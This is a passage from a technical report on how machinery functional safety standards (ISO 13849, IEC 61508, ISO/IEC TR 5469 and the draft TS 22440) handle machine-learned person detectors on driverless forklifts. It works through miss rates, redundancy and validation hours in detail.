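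Self-driving mining trucks are a better test because they are heavy, complex and built by large companies, so three of the explanations above would predict a safety case. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) summarises the relevant standard, ISO 17757, as a risk assessment process with general safety requirements. It then recommends the safety case separately, as a promising approach that developers have tried out in shipping, which strongly suggests that ISO 17757 does not already require one. Mining trucks seem to follow the practice of the machinery standards because they are classed as machines.

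Tiusanen and colleagues want a safety case because, under ISO 17757, safety requirements have to reflect the conditions and risks of the particular site, which the manufacturer does not control. Their test case is a container terminal where about half a dozen automated machines share routes with manually driven trucks and pedestrians. They accept that full automation, with people kept out, would be easier to make safe, but small ports cannot easily do that. A safety case would give the designers and the port a common document for checking that the machines are safe there. The British railways used safety cases in much the same way.

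### What still holds for the driverless forklift

Lower risk is a poor reason for treating the forklift differently from a car. The Association for Advancing Automation points out that machinery safety developed in workplaces where the employer can control access, while cars share the road with untrained members of the public. A warehouse can train its staff and mark the forklift's routes, but the forklift can still kill someone, and a self-parking car is about as slow and also meets people on foot. The claims that machines are simple and don't need AI no longer apply, since the forklift relies on a trained detector to find people.

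Being able to stop still makes a machine safer, but the controller can't always detect when it needs to stop. It can stop a truck if the camera goes dark, but it gets no signal to stop if the detector misses a crouching worker and reports an empty aisle. Some developers also want machines to do more than stop. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots that would steer around people, in yards with cyclists, and such a robot has to predict where everyone is going.

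Most companies that build or install such trucks would still prefer to buy a certified detector. The harmonised standards still give them a presumption of conformity for the brakes and the controller, but for the detector it applies only as far as those standards cover it. A certificate is also valid only under stated conditions, which can be hard to guarantee for a detector. In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera can find workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the warehouse might have to restrict what people wear. Someone has to combine the supplier's knowledge that the camera relies on body heat with the warehouse's knowledge that its workers wear winter jackets. The more companies share the work, the less likely one of them is to do this without being asked.

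ISO 3691-4 treats the driverless forklift as a machine because of regulatory habit, which is no evidence that the truck will stop. A railway signalling supplier has an independent assessor who reads its safety case, but the forklift's builder has such a reader only if the law requires an independent body to assess the truck before sale.

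## Why learned components fall outside the assumptions of machinery standards

Builders who follow ISO 13849 or IEC 61508 rely on the standards committees for the premise that the prescribed measures keep systematic failures rare. That premise depends on the assumptions that the safety function can be specified completely, that danger arises only from faults, that a disciplined process keeps software faults rare, and that reviewers can read the design line by line. It also depends on tests covering the conditions that matter and on the product not changing after the builder validates it. An ordinary press control meets these assumptions reasonably well, but the forklift's person detector does not.

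### Specifying a person

The designer of a light curtain or laser scanner can specify in physical terms what the sensor must detect, such as any object above a certain size or reflectivity, and a tester can check this by holding a test piece in the detection zone. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the Slovenian printing of a draft international standard for sensors that protect people, notes that existing sensor standards describe adult body parts by their geometry and reflectivity.

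Specifying "person" for a camera is much harder. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined this problem for cars. That standard assumes that developers fully specify each component's behaviour and verify each refinement against its specification. With a learned component, a training set takes the place of the specification, and it is always incomplete. Developers can state the overall requirement ("identify pedestrians") and specify which pictures to collect, but nobody can write down necessary and sufficient conditions for looking like a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggest that rules can only partly capture such human categories and that examples are also needed, so functions like this may require machine learning.

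Partial rules are still possible. If the detector reports a pedestrian more than nine feet tall, the software can discard the report. This removes a false alarm but does not help find a worker the detector has missed. In the Siemens presentation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller calls the general approach "specification by example".

Some builders can avoid the problem by making the machine stop for any object in its path. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that groups the points from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures in three dimensions, into objects of any kind. The forklift stops if one of them is about to cross its path. "Any object in the path" is easier to specify than "person", but the forklift then stands still until an operator intervenes, even if the object was an empty box. Warehouse forklifts that should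 treat boxes and people differently need a way to tell them apart.

### A missed person when nothing has failed

In the earlier example, a worker in white overalls crouches beside a pallet of white boxes, and the detector reports an empty aisle. The camera, processor and brakes pass every self-test, and the software runs as its developers built it. In the draft sensor standard, IEC defines a failure as the "termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function". The detector never had the ability to find this worker, so the miss is not a failure under this definition. It comes from a functional insufficiency, a type of cause that ISO 21448 addresses in cars.

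Zeller contrasts the chain of events in functional safety, where a fault leads to an error, then a failure, then a hazard, with one in which a functional insufficiency combines with a triggering condition to produce hazardous behaviour. For the forklift, the insufficiency might be that the model learned too little about crouching people with low contrast. The white boxes are the triggering condition, since the detector might have found the same worker in front of a brown shelf. The hazardous behaviour is that the truck drives on.

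Much of the protection in ISO 13849 comes from detecting faults, for example by comparing the two guard switches on the press. But when the person detector misses someone, its output looks the same as when the aisle is empty. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure. The diagnostic coverage for such misses is zero unless the designer adds another source of information about people in the aisle, or a monitor that recognises difficult images.

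One could still call the miss a systematic failure and trace it to a gap in the training data. The IEC draft allows for this by counting deficiencies in specification or design as possible causes of a fault. Engineers can also analyse the consequences in the usual way. Salay and colleagues point out that most ordinary software also fails by giving a wrong output for some input. However, the builder still would not know how often the miss will happen. In 2023, Zeller reported that no method yet existed for quantifying such deficiencies.

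### Good process and readable design

Most faults in ordinary software begin as someone's mistake, which later reviews and tests may catch. A trained model can be wrong even if nobody made a mistake, because training adjusts the model to do well across its examples as a whole and usually leaves some errors. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argue that a learned component's outputs can be wrong even after a fully reliable design and implementation process. They conclude that such components cannot directly meet the requirements of functional safety standards.

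Even careful development can leave a learned component with many errors. Essien and Frimpong (2026), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors*, used 31,396 images from underground coal mines to train and test four detectors. They avoided splitting closely related images between the training and test sets, because that would have inflated the results. The best detector achieved an F1 score of 0.87, which combines recall (the share of people found) and precision (the share of detections that really are people). If the two were equal, the detector missed about 13% of the miners marked in the images, and whatever the precision, it missed at most 24%. These were research models not developed to IEC 61508, but it is hard to see which of the standard's software techniques would have enabled the detector to find the miners it missed.

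Reviewing the design is difficult too. A reviewer can compare the forklift's control program with its specification line by line. The detector, however, consists of a program that performs calculations and a very large set of numbers from training. The reviewer can read the program, but cannot tell from the numbers whether the detector can find a crouching worker.

Salay and colleagues assessed the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual software units. Some work without modification, such as injecting faults, which testers can do in a neural network by breaking links or changing numbers at random. Others, such as walking through the design with colleagues, need adapting. Some have no equivalent for neural networks, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes.

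They count boundary value analysis, which tests a program at the edges of its input ranges, among the techniques that apply directly, because a tester doesn't need to look inside the component. Morikawa and Matsubara, who write that it cannot be applied to learned components, are closer to the truth. A tester can place a dummy at the edge of the forklift's detection range, but the result supports a much narrower conclusion than the same kind of test on an ordinary program. In an ordinary program, a few such tests can represent many others, because the code treats all values between two limits alike and a reviewer can confirm this. A detector that finds the dummy at eight metres could still miss it at six metres in different light.

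### Conditions that tests leave out

Adler and Klaes argue that engineers can hardly foresee and test every relevant condition when a machine's surroundings are unknown or unrestricted. Even in a warehouse, which is more predictable than an open yard, posture, clothing, lighting, distance, obstruction and dirt on the lens can all vary. With ten values for each of these six factors, there are a million combinations.

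A change in conditions can greatly affect how many people a detector finds. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, applied a ready-made detector to public videos of pedestrians filmed from raised cameras. The detector found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another. In a quick trial on six frames from an almost overhead camera, it found 9%. A forklift builder would train the detector for the actual camera position, so these figures do not predict how well a forklift's detector would perform. But they suggest that a builder who moves the camera higher up the mast can't rely on the old test results.

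Zimmermann and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects images in which a detector is likely to miss someone. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. It found 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted, but 71.4% in accepted images with rain, snow or fog. The average across six unfamiliar types of image was 34.2%, although most of these were drawings, paintings or similar, which matter less in a warehouse.

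A detector can also miss objects despite a high score. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports a mean average precision of 100% for a factory robot's detector, evaluated on synthetic images. In the same results, recall for bolts was 0.92, so the detector missed 8% of them. Mean average precision summarises performance over many possible detector settings, but a warehouse truck runs with only one.

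*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar-based detectors for cars, proposes a statistical test of whether a performance target met under one condition is also met under another. A builder could use a test like this to check the assumption about coverage, but would still have to think of each condition and collect data for it, and might overlook one such as white overalls against white boxes.

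### Misses per hour

To compare detection errors with a performance level, we need to know how often the truck fails to detect a person it should stop for. Recall per image doesn't give this directly because, as with the stop-sign detector for cars, the camera takes many pictures during one encounter, and misses in successive frames tend to occur together. Taiwo and Ekechi therefore count whole dangerous events as well as frames.

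Engineers can set a limit for whole events in the same way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a component that detects an airfield sign while an aircraft taxis. The developers analysed the safety of the whole system, then allocated part of the permitted failure probability to the component. The limit is fewer than 2 failures to confirm the sign per 10,000 taxi operations, however many individual frames the component gets wrong.

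For the forklift, suppose that the stopping function needs PL d, whose upper limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and that the truck meets a person in its path once an hour. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate of trained models on common tasks at between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Taking the best value and treating it as a rate per encounter gives:

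1 encounter per hour × 10⁻³ misses per encounter = 10⁻³ dangerous misses per hour

This is 1,000 times the PL d limit. Ten such trucks running 16 hours a day would together miss someone about every six days. Many of these people would step aside in time, but the builder cannot use that to excuse the misses, because the risk graph that gives PL d already includes the chance of avoiding harm.

Recent results for industrial settings do not suggest that 10⁻³ is too pessimistic, although they count images or individual detections rather than encounters. Besides the results for the mine detectors, they include an average on-site detection accuracy of 92.9%, which *Robust Pedestrian Detection and Intrusion Judgment in Coal Yard Hazard Areas* reports for a lidar system. A commercial detector trained for one warehouse might do much better, but its developer would have to improve on 10⁻³ by a factor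 of 1,000 to reach the limit.

One option is to stop the truck whenever there is any doubt. Taiwo and Ekechi simulated a version of this with stationary robots placed in the videos. One rule used the estimated distance to each person. A more cautious rule ignored depth, so it also stopped the robot for people who were far in front of it or behind it. In one scene, the cautious rule reduced missed danger from 40.6% to 13.0%, but raised unnecessary stopping from 1.1% to 20.6% of the time. It still missed some danger because no rule can respond to a person the detector has not found. Workers would also have a strong reason to switch the protection off if it left a forklift idle for a fifth of its shift.

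### Two detectors

The designer of the press reached a higher performance level by adding a second switch. Similarly, the truck could have two detectors and stop if either one found a person. If each detector misses one person in a thousand and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per encounter, which just reaches the PL d limit.

Independence is unlikely, because a worker whom one camera can barely distinguish from the background is hard for a second camera to see too. If 5% of each detector's misses are shared, the result is:

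0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter

This is 50 times the limit, and the unshared misses add very little to it. Shared misses alone would exceed the limit unless they made up less than 0.1% of the total.

Hardware designers accept a much larger shared fraction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cautiously assumes that 10% of dangerous hardware failures affect both channels. It also requires each redundant subsystem to score at least 65 points on ISO 13849's checklist of measures against common-cause failure. A 10% share can be good enough for hardware because each channel is reliable. If a channel fails dangerously 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, as the single guard switch did, shared failures contribute about 10⁻⁷. With the detectors, the same 10% would contribute 10⁻⁴. Points for surge protection also can't be used to judge whether two models miss the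 same people.

Different sensors should share fewer misses than two similar cameras. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest using three or more learned components that have different inputs, or different models, training data and development teams. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a safety controller that compares camera and lidar channels on an orchard machine. If one channel detects a person within four metres but another does not detect the required high-visibility vest, the machine can stop. This helps when at least one channel detects the person. The builder would still need evidence of how often all the channels miss the same person, which may happen too rarely to appear in an ordinary test.

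### Three million hours

Suppose a manufacturer believes that its detector meets the limit and wants to prove it by running trucks until there is enough evidence. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour, the probability of completing *T* hours without a miss would be e^(−10⁻⁶ × *T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the manufacturer has to make this probability no more than 5%:

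*T* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

Three million hours is 342 machine-years. A hundred trucks running 16 hours every day would take about five years to log that many hours, and a single miss would raise the hours needed to about 4.7 million. IEC (2023) publishes standard test plans for showing that a failure rate meets a requirement, but they assume that the rate is constant. A warehouse's miss rate may change with the season, the stock and the staff.

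Someone also has to identify the misses. If the detector overlooks a worker who then steps aside, the truck's own log shows an uneventful trip. Establishing three million hours without a miss therefore requires checking every encounter in those hours with something more reliable than the detector.

Staged encounters would be quicker. With one every 30 seconds, the manufacturer could show in about 25 hours that the detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a million would take 25,000 hours, or almost three years without a break. The staged encounters would also have to resemble the real ones, and the manufacturer cannot deliberately stage conditions that nobody has thought of.

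### Was PFH ever meant for this?

A functional safety engineer could object that these calculations misuse PFH, because the PFH of a safety function covers random hardware failures, and failing to detect a worker is not one. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on field robots, similarly suggests that performance levels concern functional safety, not detection performance, and so do not directly apply to detection algorithms. On this view, the builder should develop the software properly, meet the relevant detection standard, and verify that the sensor and algorithm are working.

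This correctly describes how to apply the standards. A builder who calculates a PFH of 10⁻⁷ from the camera, processor and brakes can rightly leave out missed detections such as the crouching worker. But the builder chose PL d because of the risk that the truck would fail to stop for someone, and the person in its path faces that risk whether a relay fails or the model misses them. If PFH excludes detection errors, something else has to keep them rare. The prescribed development measures do this for ordinary software, but there is little reason to think they would be enough for a trained detector.

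According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the likelihood that a system performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions", which is a broader goal than PFH. If those conditions include workers who crouch in an aisle, the truck has to stop for them too.

IEC's committee for machinery electronics also seems to recognise the gap. In its draft sensor standard, the committee states that IEC 61508, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 do not give enough guidance to prevent sensors from failing to detect an object under certain environmental conditions, and that this can cause an intolerable risk. The draft uses the term "loss of detection capability" for any case in which a sensor used within its specified limits does not detect what it should, and sets numerical limits on such losses caused by environmental interference.

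The sensor specification of 2019, which the draft would replace, already contained limits of this kind. Morikawa and Matsubara apply them to learned components by dividing the permitted PFH by the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3, they quote a maximum probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a dangerous output, which corresponds to a PFH of 10⁻⁷ divided by four demands per hour. For the forklift, the same division gives the limit of 10⁻⁶ per encounter used above. Applying the calculation to a trained detector is their proposal, but comparing detection errors with a target failure rate has precedent in machinery safety.

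### What ordinary software shares

Several of these problems existed before machine learning, including incomplete specifications and systematic failures whose probability nobody can calculate. Testers can't try every input to a large conventional program, and nobody can hold all of its code in mind. The three million hours would also apply to a conventional program if test hours were the only evidence for it.

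Test results are usually not the only evidence. The program that stops the press has a small task, a specification that engineers can check and code that they can read, and builders have long experience with similar programs. The forklift's builder has much less of this evidence and has to rely more on test results.

Developers also handle known errors differently in the two kinds of software. If a programmer found that the press control ignored one guard opening in a thousand, nobody would release it until the programmer had fixed the cause. The developer of a person detector measures a similar error rate, tries to reduce it, and eventually has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. The builder can make these errors less dangerous by limiting the truck's speed or adding a conventional sensor, but ISO 13849's software measures include no rule for deciding how many missed people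 are acceptable.

### Frozen models and models that learn in use

The last assumption is that the product stays as the builder validated it. A learned component can satisfy this assumption if its developers freeze the model, meaning they fix its parameters before release. The model then learns nothing new while the truck is in use. Like a conventional program, it gives the same result for the same picture on the first day and five years later, apart from hardware faults and small differences in timing or calculation.

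Changes in the warehouse can make the detector less reliable even if its software stays the same. If the company buys new overalls or replaces its lamps, the detector may miss people it used to find. Builders therefore have to record the conditions in which they validated the detector, and somebody has to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

Developers will sometimes want to correct a frozen model by retraining it with more pictures. With a conventional program, they can often trace which functions a change affects and concentrate their tests there, but retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input. Salay and colleagues note that even training on the same data may produce a different model. A version that has learned to find people in white overalls might therefore miss some people the old version found. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the builder has to revalidate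 the whole learned system after any retraining. The new version also can't rely on the old version's record of safe operation, because IEC 61508 accepts a long history of use as evidence only if the software is exactly the same.

A model that learns in use keeps changing its parameters after the truck enters service. Such models are a subset of learned components, and European law has a related term, "self-evolving". A model is not in this subset if the truck only records difficult scenes and developers later use the recordings to train, validate and release a new frozen version. But if the truck updates its own detector overnight, the builder's validation covers only the version that left the factory. Two identical trucks working in different aisles could have different, untested detectors within a week.

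## What functional safety standards now say about machine learning

A forklift builder can install a trained model without relying on it to protect anyone. The standards help a fair amount when a conventional device still protects people, but very little when only the model does.

### Three ways to use a trained model

The most cautious design keeps the model out of the safety function. The truck's camera finds pallets and reads their labels, while a laser scanner with conventional software stops the truck for anything in its path. If the model makes a mistake, the truck fetches the wrong pallet. The builder has to show that the camera system can't interfere with the scanner, for example by overloading a shared processor, and can then apply ISO 13849 as usual. The drawback is that the truck stops for an empty box just as it does for a person.

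In a supervised design, the model drives and a conventional safety function limits or stops it. On a truck, for example, the model might choose the route and speed, and slow down early for people. Its errors could be dangerous, so a scanner and a conventional speed limiter have to prevent them from causing harm. Suppose the scanner has a range of 4 metres, and the truck takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². From 3 m/s the truck needs 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 metres to stop, which is just within the scanner's range. From 4 m/s it needs 6 metres, so the limiter has to hold the truck to about 3 m/s, even if the camera can detect people 20 metres away.

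The builder can also let the model perform the safety function, so that the truck stops for a person only if the model detects one. The truck can then drive faster and make fewer needless stops, but the builder has to show that the model hardly ever misses anyone. For PL d and one encounter an hour, that means no more than one miss in a million encounters.

A design can easily shift from supervising the model to relying on it. Suppose the scanner keeps stopping the truck beside boxes that stick out into the aisle, so the builder lets the model shorten the scanner's zone to 1 metre whenever it detects nobody. If the model then misses the crouching worker, the scanner reacts far too late for a truck travelling at 3 m/s. The model has become part of the safety function, even if the drawings still show the scanner as the device that stops the truck.

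### Machines that learn within limits

The machinery safety committee first took up machine learning in ISO/TR 22100-5, a short technical report from ISO (2021). It explains how designers can apply the risk assessment in ISO 12100 to machines that use machine learning within specified limits. It excludes machines whose learning could take them beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, and safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors. The report therefore helps with a model that reads pallet labels, but not with the forklift's person detector.

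One of its examples is a laser cutting machine that lifts finished parts out of a metal sheet with 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. If a part sticks, the machine tries other ways of freeing it and learns which ones work. Guards keep people away from the table, so a bad choice by the model doesn't injure anyone directly. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, add that the risk assessment must allow for how often people have to open the guards to clear stuck parts, and that the learned strategy must not make them do so more often than the assessment allows. Opening the guards more often wears them out sooner. In the earlier calculation for the press, twice as many openings would halve the interlock switch's mean time to dangerous failure, from 174 years to 87.

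Mattiuzzo and colleagues work for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, and for BAuA, the federal occupational safety institute. They sort control systems by what the decisions of their software can do to safety and whether anyone can assess those decisions with proven methods:

- Case 0: the decisions cannot affect safety. The laser cutter belongs here.
- Case 1: they affect safety, but proven methods are enough to assess them.
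- Case 2a: proven methods are not enough, but the rest of the machine reliably prevents the decisions from raising the risk above the accepted level.
- Case 2b: proven methods are not enough, and nothing else reliably prevents this.

The scheme treats some kinds of AI differently from others. For case 1, Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a die-casting plant that shuts down if its pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. A decision tree checks the sensors and the network for faults and triggers a stop when it detects one. Engineers can read the tree, and it doesn't learn further in use, so they can check it with established software methods.

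Two versions of a driverless transport system show the difference between cases 2a and 2b. Both share their area with people and use machine learning to improve their navigation. In the acceptable version, protective sensors and conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions. In the unacceptable version, a model that nobody can interpret adjusts the speed and keeps learning in service. The hazards may be the same in both, but nobody can establish how large the risk is in the second.

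A forklift that relies on a frozen person detector doesn't learn in service, but it still looks like case 2b, because even a fixed model can be hard to assess, as Mattiuzzo and colleagues note, and the truck has no other device to detect people the model misses. They also list what would make the unacceptable transport system acceptable: a recognised development method for its software, a way to check the model's reliability, a safety function that reaches its PL or SIL with the model included, and a check after each round of learning. Only the last of these wouldn't apply to a frozen detector.

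### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Most later work builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

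TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. For class I, developers can use the existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, nobody knew of such methods when the report came out. A single detector can contain components from more than one class. The library code that carries out its calculations is ordinary software and belongs in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III.

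The report also grades how a system uses AI. The table adds an invented forklift example for each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A model decides whether the truck stops for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making such decisions | A model checks the camera for a dirty lens |
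| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model proposes stopping rules, which engineers then program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model helps engineers design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model drives the truck, and the scanner can stop it |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A model reads pallet labels |

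At level D, developers may use any class of AI, including models that keep learning in service. At every other level the report allows only models trained beforehand, which rules out a truck that retrains its person detector overnight. For Class II technology at levels A1 to C, the developer must assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" from the standards and from the literature the report reviews. Class III technology has no accepted route at these levels.

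A developer who places a person detector in class II rather than class III is claiming that methods exist to make it safe enough for this use. That claim is the point in dispute, and the classification does not settle it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such methods work better in some applications and usage levels than in others. The same model could reasonably be class II on a slow cart that needs PL a and class III on a forklift that needs PL d.

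An annex comments on how each technique in the software tables of IEC 61508 applies to AI. It is meant for class I elements, and many entries state only that the technique applies as usual. The entry on tracing software requirements back to safety requirements is less definite, because a pedestrian is hard to define. It refers to sensor standards, which instead specify something measurable, such as that a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. A developer can trace and test such a requirement whatever technology the system uses, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the truck recognises every person.

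### Backup, supervisor and redundancy

TR 5469 favors using an architecture that stays safe when the model makes an error, rather than only improving the model. It describes three such architectures, which developers can combine.

With a backup, a monitor checks the model and switches to a simpler conventional controller, or cuts the power, when something looks wrong. The monitor may check whether the camera picture resembles the training data or whether the output is plausible. Neither check is dependable, because small disturbances can mislead a network and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. On the forklift, a monitor could well detect fog or a smeared lens, but it would probably not flag a worker in white overalls in front of white boxes, because that is an ordinary warehouse picture.

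A supervisor is a conventional function that confines the model to a safe range. If the limits are too tight, they dictate the machine's behaviour and the model serves little purpose. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also warns that limiting the output is usually not enough for a machine that responds slowly. If a supervisor lowers the permitted speed to 1 m/s when someone appears 2 metres ahead, a truck travelling at 3 m/s will still hit that person, because it needs 3.75 metres to stop. The supervisor has to make sure at every moment that the truck can still reach a safe state. Control engineers have methods for calculating such limits, but the results tend to be cautious, so they slow the machine down.

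With redundancy, several models do the same job and the system compares or combines their outputs. TR 5469 recommends making the models as different as possible by using separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. It allows developers to argue that the models have no common cause of failure and to support this with simulation. This argument is weak for the forklift, because the two-detector calculation worked only if shared misses made up less than 0.1% of the total, and a simulation can reveal a shared miss only if someone thought to include the scene that causes it.

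If a model works without any of these safeguards, TR 5469 advises developers to derive the size of the test set from the target failure rate and the desired confidence, and to include rare but dangerous events more often than they occur in reality. This gives a statistical limit on the error rate, which holds only if the test data are similar enough to the conditions in which the machine will operate.

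### Five concepts and a sensor specification

Before TR 5469 appeared, Morikawa and Matsubara compared five ways to make a learned component comply with functional safety standards. They scored each method from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work needed after retraining, so a lower total is better.

A conventional monitor that takes over the whole safety requirement lets the builder treat the model as not safety-related. It scored 7, with most of the cost in hardware. The other four concepts rely on the model itself. Using three or more diverse models scored 11, the worst result. A development process built on explainable AI, meaning techniques that show why a model gave a particular output, scored 7. Measuring the rate of dangerous errors and relying on a long record of use each scored 5. Morikawa and Matsubara favour combining the explainable process with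 measurement, though they concede that no existing technique or combination of techniques fully meets the standards' process requirements. The scores are two people's judgement and weight all four criteria equally, whereas a builder who cares more about certainty than cost would put the monitor first.

Their limits for measurement come from the 2019 sensor specification, IEC TS 62998-1, which sorts sensors into performance classes by the largest acceptable probability of a dangerous output:

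| Performance class | Largest acceptable probability of a dangerous output |
|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

SIL 3 requires class E. With four demands per hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per demand, or one miss in four million encounters, which is class D. That would be the natural class for a forklift that needs PL d. A detector that misses one person in a thousand would reach only class A.

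Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the method with a model that estimates the distance to an object, and they assume that its errors follow a normal distribution. To keep the probability of an error larger than the safety margin below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the margin has to be about 5.2 standard deviations wide on each side. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the truck needs an extra 52 centimetres of clearance. The calculation assumes that errors still follow the normal distribution more than five standard deviations from the mean, where a developer has almost no data. It also leaves out the worst error, which is failing to detect a worker, because the model then gives no distance at all.

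### TS 22440: requirements still in draft

TR 5469 is informative, so a builder cannot claim to conform to it. The binding version is to be a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO/IEC first planned the specification as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 it deleted that project and registered a separate part 1 for requirements. Part 2 contains guidance and part 3 contains examples.

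The specification was still unpublished in mid-2026. The comment period for a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) advertised a 30 June webinar by a voting member of the working group, and warned that the webinar was based on a draft that might change.

According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the notice of the German version, part 1 will set requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Builders are to use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to them. Part 1 may still require a safety case or an assurance argument, since TR 5469 includes a role for argument, but the stated scope mentions neither.

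According to BSI, the British standards body, the working group combines an AI committee and a functional safety committee. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the group's direction before a meeting in Sydney. He worried about people who put some data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". In the mailing list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) said he wanted AI developers to learn requirements management and configuration management, and to give solid proof that their concept is valid. Requirements and configuration management are familiar process measures, but the proof is harder to prescribe because it depends on the concept.

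Kindermann also expected that anyone using AI for safety at that time would have to explain why they took the risk, and that someone might one day have to explain why they had not used it. If trained detectors begin to prevent accidents that scanners miss, a standard that leaves them out will be hard to defend.

### Artificial intelligence in the new IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and, according to Morikawa and Matsubara, does not recommend it. The third edition adopts the classes from TR 5469 as "software technology classes", which IEC defines in its 2025 draft of part 4. Under the draft of part 1, the standard applies unchanged to class I software, and applies to class II software only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440.

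That sentence omits class III software, which appears only in a note that allows a SIL for the hardware running software of any class. A supplier could therefore advertise a SIL 2 processor running a class III person detector, but the buyer could not tell from the SIL whether the detector finds people. However, the scope of the draft of part 3, on software, lists all three classes, but in a sentence so garbled that it looks like an editing error. Part 1 is the better guide to what the committee meant, because it sets the general requirements and its wording is clear.

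The final drafts do not seem to go further. In a summary of the final text of part 1, IEC lists a clarification on AI among the main changes, but says the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. The two clauses it cites deal with human factors and security. For part 3, IEC lists ten changes, and none is a requirement specific to machine learning. One concerns guidance on "data driven systems", which might cover trained models but would not be binding. Neither summary mentions class III.

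The new edition of IEC 61508 will therefore depend on TS 22440 for the software most relevant to this report. If the new edition appears in early 2027 as expected and TS 22440 comes later, the standard will allow a class II detector in principle, but there will be no published requirements for its developer to meet.

ISO 13849 has made even less progress on AI. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 was already out when TR 5469 reported in January 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI. Mattiuzzo and colleagues had asked in 2021 whether the software rules in the draft would be enough for AI, and the published rules still follow a conventional V model.

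### New tables or arguments?

Committees could respond to machine learning by writing new tables of measures or by asking developers to argue that their own measures are enough. So far, the machinery and general standards lean towards tables. IEC's draft of the software part keeps its binding annex on selecting techniques, TR 5469 reinterprets those techniques for AI, and TS 22440, according to its scope, will include requirements on further techniques.

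TR 5469 gives argument a role. Developers first decide which properties they want at each of three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. They then choose methods for achieving these properties and set criteria for accepting the results. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an overall acceptance argument has to show that the criteria fit a general principle for acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. The argument may take the form of an assurance case. This goes further than the tables in IEC 61508, because someone has to explain why passing the chosen tests makes the risk acceptable. But TR 5469 only gives advice and sets no requirements, whereas ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for cars, devotes a whole clause to assurance arguments (ISO, 2024).

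Mattiuzzo and colleagues are wary of relying on safety arguments for AI. They accept that nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used such arguments as strong circumstantial evidence where proof is impossible. For AI, they want someone to show first that the criteria behind the arguments are complete and reliable. They also object that this approach defines safety mainly by verifiable process criteria rather than verifiable properties of the product. The demand for reliable criteria is fair, but the objection about process applies equally to existing practice, since ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 also judge software largely by how it was developed.

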